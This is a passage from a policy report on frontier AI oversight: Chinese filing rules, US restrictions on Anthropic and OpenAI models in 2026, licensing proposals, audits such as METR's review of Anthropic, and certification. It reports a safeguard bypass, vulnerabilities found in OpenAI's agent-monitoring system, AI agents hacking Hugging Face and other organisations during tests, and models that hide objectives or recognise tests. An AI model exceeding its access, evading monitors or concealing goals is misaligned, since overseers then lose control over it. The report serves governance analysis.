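Developers send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, but this is only a filing, because the Commission can normally restrict a model only after its release.

### China's filing procedure

China has required a check on public services since 15 August 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) took effect. The administration, known as the CAC, is the country's internet regulator. The Guangzhou municipal government's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration* explains the procedure to companies. It runs roughly as follows:

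1. The company works out whether it needs to file. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. The duty to file applies to those able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to include most public chatbots.
2. The company carries out a security assessment, either itself or through a contractor.
3. It applies to the CAC's provincial office, which passes the application up to the national office.
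4. If the service passes, the CAC publishes its filing number.
5. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company also files its algorithm, with a signed commitment and a report on its own safety assessment.

The algorithm filing is a notice that the company can send after launch. The model filing works more like a licence, because the service has to pass a government check. A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model needs only a lighter registration.

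The assessment follows *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), a national standard that China's market regulator, SAMR, put into effect in November 2025. The standard covers training data, the model and the company's safety measures. According to Jia's *Clarifying the Logic of Algorithm Safety (Impact) Assessment*, it grew out of a non-binding technical document of February 2024 that gave officials a reference for judging services.

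The 2024 document specified numerical pass marks. Testers drew at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. That tolerance might suit offensive remarks, but even one useful answer about making a virus could be too dangerous to allow.

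Most of the risks checked are about content. Article 4 of the measures prohibits output that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that might help write malware or make biological weapons, or that might copy themselves, but it set no pass mark for any of these. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a company doesn't have to file a dangerous model that it uses only internally.

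Some Chinese experts want checks that go beyond the CAC's requirements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, recommends setting thresholds in advance and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. This advice to governments and companies does not change what the CAC requires.

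By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services. It publishes the services that pass but not those it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate or tell whether a test result or a political judgement decided a case. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

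App stores do some of the enforcement, and they can remove an app immediately without going to court. Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT in July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect. The store told the developers they lacked permits required under earlier rules.

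### The American interventions of June 2026

The United States had no licensing system when it restricted access to the newest models of two developers within two weeks.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of control | An export licence requirement, three days after release | A request to limit the release |
| Legal basis | Export control law, though its reach is disputed | None |
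| Who had access meanwhile | No customers at first; some American organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 companies approved by the government |
| Duration | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July |
| How it ended | The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a safeguard | OpenAI launched the model after further government tests |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos has fewer. After Anthropic released them on 9 June, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials asked Anthropic to hold the models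 back but failed to persuade it. The Commerce Department then required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which binds one company immediately and without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covers chatbot access, because users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, a method called distillation. But the rules don't count giving a foreigner software in machine-readable form as this kind of export,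 even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to accept the government's authority, since some outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But he thought it far from clear that all remote use counted. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not fully cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order.

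The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks described a flaw that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used another model.

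Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown. The Commerce Department first let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

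Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. When Axios reported that the administration had given its approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

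On paper, giving the government early access to a model is voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence, but the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could turn to export law ten days later. OpenAI had already seen Commerce do this when it agreed to its own "voluntary" preview.

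Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* that the August framework for these reviews was still unpublished in mid-October. People briefed on it told Axios that it excludes open models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Excluding open models is odd for a check before release, because nobody can recall their weights once they are released.

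Countries without leading developers have less leverage. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, but only if the developers agree. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute but dropped that request by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In December the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a national AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

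### Proposals for a licence

The best-known case for licensing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), predates all of these events. Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is available, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release.

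The paper proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to a regulator, and a way to make them comply. The standards would include a risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, a release decision based on the results, and monitoring afterwards. For compliance, governments could start with voluntary certification or let a regulator impose penalties. They could go further and require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one. Licensing the training would matter if someone might steal the model before its release.

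Under Rasser's more detailed proposal, Congress would create an independent agency to review each frontier model in the 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If a serious threat emerged later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. A narrow flaw in the safeguards would call for a patch and monitoring, while more serious flaws would call for narrower access or a temporary restriction. The government would bear the burden of proof, and its orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines.

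Two days before the export order, Amodei called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

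### Objections to licensing

Sacks opposes licensing because he expects the largest developers to capture the regulator. Even with an honest regulator, licensing would favour them to some extent, because much of the cost of a review is fixed. A $5 million review would cost a company with annual revenue of $20 billion 0.025% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with revenue of $20 million 25%. Limiting licences to frontier models, as the AI Act limits its heavier duties, would spare most start-ups, but not a smaller competitor whose next model would cross the threshold.

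Rasser replies that the existing arrangement is already a form of capture, since a competitor's private report to a cabinet member led to two models being taken off the market. He proposes that Congress fund the agency, so that it doesn't depend on industry fees, and that former officials be required to wait before working for developers. Informal review has also shut out smaller firms. Companies that the White House did not invite to its August meetings did not learn what was in the framework.

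Another objection is that the tests are too weak to support a yes-or-no decision. American and British officials, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release, yet Amazon's researchers found a gap within days. Anthropic says no developer can prevent every bypass. A regulator that insisted on perfect safeguards would never license anything, so it would have to decide how much imperfection to allow. As of June, nobody had set that limit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says even the administration seemed not to know what a company had to do to get approval.

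Supporters of licensing can argue that a graded response needs less certainty than a ban. For part of the problem, Anthropic and its partners have proposed a scale that rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On such a scale, Amazon's finding would probably have led to a patch. Scoring takes staff, though, and Rasser estimates that CAISI has roughly 30. CAISI has nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that a lack of money limits the checking of specific claims more than a lack of methods does. It is less clear whether anyone can reliably show that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability.

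The events of 2026 make political misuse easy to imagine. The Pentagon had been feuding publicly with Anthropic for months, and the defence secretary celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules an administration could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. None of this proves that the order was retaliation, and Rasser's argument doesn't depend on whether it was. He wants written findings and court review because they would expose a bad reason for an order, whoever was in power. They would not prevent every abuse, since courts tend to defer to the executive on national security and a delay of a few weeks can harm a company even if it eventually wins.

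Licensing a release does not prevent harm that happens before it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone would have applied for a licence. The August framework would help a little, because it limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires detailed logs. But Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, by which time staff may have been using them for months. Anderljung and colleagues' licence for training would come early enough, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not exist yet. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has called for more visibility into how companies use their models internally, compulsory incident reports and the power to investigate. A regulator with those powers could step in when a model first became dangerous, even if the developer did not plan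 to sell it.

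## Audits by outside parties

An audit is a structured examination of a developer's claims, models or practices against stated criteria. A regulator would need to know what was happening inside a company to act before a release, and few governments employ enough people to find out. Outside auditors can do some of this work without a new law. They usually can't impose sanctions, so someone else has to act on what they find.

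### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a claim to examine, criteria for judging it, access to the developer, evidence, an opinion, and a reader who relies on that opinion. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had all of these. Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR asked whether the report's information was adequate and its reasoning rigorous, and Anthropic gave METR some unpublished material for the review.

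Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR considered the evidence inadequate but the conclusion correct, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields. If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the report.

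The survey was poor even though its answer was right this time, and a verdict of "pass" would have hidden that. A board member needs to know about the poor quality when deciding whether to trust the same survey for the next, more capable model. The review was also limited in scope. Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

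Many claims are too vague to audit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that what companies say about losing control of AI is too general to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and gathering new evidence. That makes sense for loss of control, which nobody knows how to measure well. But an auditor can simply check a claim that at most 30 employees can copy a model's weights.

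### Auditing a model, a company or a promise

Suppose a developer promises to test before release whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to add a filter to any model that fails. An audit of the *model* would test whether the filter works. An audit of the company's *practices* would examine who can switch off the filter, whether it also applies to employees, and what happens when someone reports a gap. An audit of *compliance* would check the dates of the tests and the release against the promise. The results could differ, since a developer could keep its promise with a filter that anyone can bypass, or run the tests a week late and have an excellent filter.

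METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. An audit of OpenAI's released models would have missed these vulnerabilities because customers never see the monitoring system.

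*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends examining the whole company, because risk depends on how a developer's software, hardware and management work together. A model can also do harm without ever going on sale, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. Audits should cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. In each area, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

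It is less certain that good practices produce safe models. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of interview questions and a scoring guide that cover both how a system was built and how well it works. The researchers tested these on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing. The method revealed problems specific to each system, but the researchers did not try to establish whether better processes had caused better results. Both tools are also far simpler than a frontier model.

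### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same opinion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that an audit at AAL-2 or above would take months or longer and could include interviews with staff about how the company's processes work in practice.

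| Level | Access and time | What an audit could detect | Feasible in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited engagement that relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly faults in a particular system | Yes, as the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Months or more, with non-public records and staff interviews | Weaknesses across the company, and claims that its records contradict | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
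| AAL-3 | Months or more, with fewer of the company's statements taken on trust | Problems that the company's own account would hide | No |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to check even the company's basic assertions | Any deception serious enough to change the opinion | No |

If a developer deleted its worst test results from the file it gives to auditors, an AAL-1 auditor could easily miss the deletion. An AAL-2 auditor might find the results in the original logs or hear about them from an engineer. If the developer had also altered the logs and told its engineers what to say, the auditor would need to verify the logs independently, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that for a company of this size.

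Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for those closest to the state of the art. They also want each audit opinion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they change, since a new version of a model can make a careful report misleading within days. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably do some of these audits. That is a reason to ask others how many audits are worth their cost, though it doesn't undermine the levels themselves.

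### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the most thorough outside examination of a frontier developer so far, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic invited METR to do so while preparing for its stock market listing, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

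METR interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from each stage of training, the computing power each stage used, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out the value of another item, the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders normally see only the release date, and by then a model may have been helping to build its successor for months. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

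Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

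The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The cause was harder to work out. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, this means that Anthropic's pace of progress, which had doubled, would have risen only about 20% without AI's help. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

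In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The gap between 12 and 2 is not surprising, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run, and the result may be useless.

Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking much of this. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A table in its report shows what it could and could not discuss. It could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the report's most important finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz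 (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR's own calculation gave 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

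The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not exactly false. But no one can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and the company's own policy required it to do more at a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Only someone with the private version could have noticed how much the public sentence left out.

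Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published. But Anthropic had already warned investors, so the timing alone doesn't show that METR prompted the declaration.

### Independence and control of the evidence

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what METR could see and what the public could read. The company could refuse individual requests. Partway through the audit, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, and Anthropic may have had a good reason. But an auditor with a legal right to the figures could have insisted on seeing them.

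The Anthropic report also falls well short of a standard that Cotra set out in September. Cotra argued that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but that evaluators should publish enough evidence for scientists to form their own judgements on difficult questions. This evidence would also help scientists tell good evaluators from those that are merely friendly to the developer. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard. Readers of the Anthropic report have to take much more on trust. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Brundage and colleagues propose a less confrontational solution, in which the public reads a redacted report while the board, executives and in some cases a regulator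 receive the full text.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. The paper cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

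METR's published opinions count against the claim that these ties have made it less critical of Anthropic. In its review of the February report, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and two weeks before the company's stock market debut, it questioned how Anthropic had described a threshold. However, readers can't see any criticism that METR decided not to make.

Gyges's argument about power is stronger. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't remove them. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

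Evaluators' job prospects can also create a conflict of interest. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, and that Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Using several evaluators helps because if a company dismissed one, the others would still evaluate it.

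Deep access also makes the auditor a target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of METR's credit. In May other attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes no sensitive information leaked but treated both incidents as near misses. An auditor that holds several developers' secrets needs security about as good as theirs, which is expensive for a small non-profit.

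### What tests of behaviour can't rule out

Auditors who test a model by observing its behavior can't rule out rare dangerous answers, even if they are fully independent and have better access to the company. Suppose they send a model 3,000 typical requests and get no dangerous answers. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests would produce one (the standard approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests). If the model handles 10 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 10,000 dangerous answers daily. This estimate also holds only if real requests resemble the test requests, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that don't.

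Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, are most concerned about the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Tests are good evidence that a model has an ability, because the model only has to succeed. They can also support limited claims about bias or reliability. But a model that hid an objective throughout testing would produce the same record as a model without one. Research has already found that models from several developers can sometimes tell a test from real use.

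Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the tests would expose one 90% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. But if the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, a clean result leaves the chance at 5%. The auditor doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. The tests therefore cannot prove that the model has no hidden objective, but they still provide some evidence if the model only sometimes recognises them.

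Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under similar conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may well be true. By this definition, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is fragile for anyone who hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu also compared the access that 21 laws and frameworks seem to presuppose with the access that outside evaluators usually got in 2024 and 2025, and called the difference the "audit gap". They judged that better access arrangements could close the gap for the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk, but that California's SB 53 presupposed access that no outside evaluator routinely had. This reading of SB 53 is debatable, because the law requires companies to publish their risk assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth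 and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy a law without closing the gap. METR's access to Anthropic's records in 2026 went further than the 2024–2025 baseline, though it did not include examining a model's internals.

### Looking inside the model, the hardware and the staff

Seth and Sankarapu recommend that laws state how much behavioural tests can prove, and that developers let evaluators study a model's internal workings as well. One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

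Even with those impressive figures, most of the probes' flags would be wrong if deception were rare. If 100 answers in 100,000 were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct, and someone would have to investigate every flag. The researchers also trained the probes on examples of deception, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are too immature to replace behavioural tests, and propose trying them under the voluntary arrangements that evaluators already have with developers.

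**Secure hardware** could help with the dispute over secrecy. Some processors have a sealed area, called an enclave, that runs an agreed program and produces a signed record of which program it ran. The developer could feed in its confidential training records, and the auditor would receive only the result, such as the share of computing power that went to safety research, the kind of figure Anthropic withdrew from METR's assessment. The enclave can't check whether the developer fed in all of its records, so an auditor would also need a way to find computers that the records omit, perhaps by inspecting data centres. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on such problems, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on solving them.

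Bodkin and colleagues propose **comprehension audits**, which would test whether a developer's employees understand the research they are responsible for. Leading developers report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Anthropic reported in August that Claude led 26% of its research and development work. An employee can approve such work without understanding it. An independent auditor would choose an important piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student, and they would have to answer without AI assistance. They would need a deep understanding of the design and a good grasp of the results, but would not have to explain a model's behaviour better than the field as a whole can.

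Staff who failed an audit would have to pause the work, and any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Auditors could check a small random sample of projects, which would probably reveal a widespread problem but miss a rare one. If staff did not understand 20% of the projects, a sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one of those projects. If they did not understand 2%, the chance would be 18%.

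No developer is known to have adopted audits that interview staff to check whether they understand their work. The evidence for these interviews comes from open-source AI projects, where the volume of code has grown and reviewers now write fewer comments per line. Staff might prepare for the interview instead of understanding the work as they go, and someone who understands a design well can still overlook a flaw in it. But the interviews would address a gap in most other audits, where a company can show that a person approved every change even if nobody read the changes.

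### Paying, choosing and judging auditors

In financial auditing, the company usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's approval of the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen more for consulting and other work than for the audit. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can penalise them.

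Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to hold auditors to account. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on people moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One possibility is that all developers pay into a fund and a public body assigns the auditors. METR avoids fees by relying on donations, but Gyges's criticism shows that donors can have interests too.

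Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the paper on comprehension audits, has also proposed that governments license private verifiers and require developers to hire one. This would let governments exclude bad auditors, though developers could still pick the most accommodating licensed one. For now, evaluators can use AEF-1, a voluntary checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets basic conditions for independence, access and transparency. It does not require access to a developer's code, staff or development process.

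There are also too few qualified people. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and its study of a single question at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks. The White House accord requires six companies to hire an auditor by 31 December. A study of that size on each of Brundage's four risk areas at all six companies would occupy about 14 people for a year. Repeating it for four major releases a year would take more than 50. That is a small number for an accounting firm, but the work requires people who understand frontier models, whom the developers also want to hire. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. It would be healthier if regulators and companies depended less on the same few experts.

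Financial auditors also have the big advantage of checking accounts against detailed, widely accepted rules. An AI auditor often has to help decide what "adequate" means before judging whether a company has achieved it. Even in accounting, investors tend to expect more from an audit than it can deliver, such as a guarantee against fraud, and researchers have long studied this "expectation gap". The gap could easily be wider for AI, because a headline that a model "passed its audit" leaves out how much the auditor could examine.

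An auditor who faces no penalty for a careless opinion has less reason to be careful. Investors can sue a financial auditor over misleading accounts, but a small non-profit auditor could never pay for the harm from a major AI accident, and the threat of a lawsuit might drive it out of the field or make its opinions too cautious to be useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith if they follow established best practice. Negligent auditors would still be liable, but honest mistakes would not always be punished. However, courts would need to know what best practice is, and auditors have barely begun to write it down for frontier AI.

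## Certification and accreditation

A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers is unlikely to read a long audit report on each, but it can check whether they hold a certificate, which is a formal statement by an authorised body that a company or product meets a standard. The certificate's usefulness depends on what the standard covers and whether the issuing body is competent.

Several organisations usually share the work:

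1. A standards body writes the requirements. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI, in December 2023.
2. A national accreditation body checks that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that work with the AI standard.
3. The certifier examines a company and issues a certificate, typically for three years.
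4. The certifier comes back for surveillance audits, normally every year, to see whether the company still meets the standard.

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation matters to a buyer who has never heard of the certifier. If a company stops meeting the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate. The company may then lose customers, but it can keep selling its models unless a law or contract requires the certificate.

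### Anthropic's certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's AI *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to manage the risks of its AI. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The controls cover areas such as data, transparency and relations with suppliers. The company must assess its AI risks and the impact of any system that could seriously affect people or society.

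In January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had received accredited certification to ISO 42001, which it called "independent validation" of its framework for managing risk. Schellman issued the certificate, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. Bodkin and colleagues report that the certificate, like one held by OpenAI, covers the development of models as well as products.

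Suppose an auditor asks how Anthropic finds out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Staff produce the written procedure, the name of the manager responsible and the records of the latest test. If the records show that staff followed the procedure, the auditor can conclude that this part of the system works as described. The auditor does not repeat the test or decide what score would be too dangerous, so the records could be in order for a dangerous model if the test questions were too easy.

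*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process for dealing with AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The standard for certifiers contains the same warning. Anthropic's models later gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. This does not show that the certifier made a mistake, because it never judged whether a model could do this. At the next surveillance visit, an auditor could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had recorded the incidents, found their causes and changed its procedures.

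Anyone can look up the certificate in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), but certifiers normally give the full audit report only to the client. Outsiders therefore don't usually learn what faults the auditors found or which of the 38 controls the company decided didn't apply to it.

It is hard to say whether the certificate changed anything at Anthropic, because the company had published a safety framework and was testing for dangerous capabilities well before 2025. There is little evidence from other companies either, because accredited certification to the standard began only in 2024–2025 (*LAAF*, 2026).

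### Certifying a company or a product

A certifier can examine how a company develops its products or test the products themselves. For child car seats, it can check that the factory has sensible procedures for design, testing and complaints, or it can crash-test a seat. ISO/IEC 42001 provides for the first kind of examination. The second kind requires technical criteria for the AI system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes one attempt at such criteria, a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six subjects, including reliability, fairness, and safety and security.

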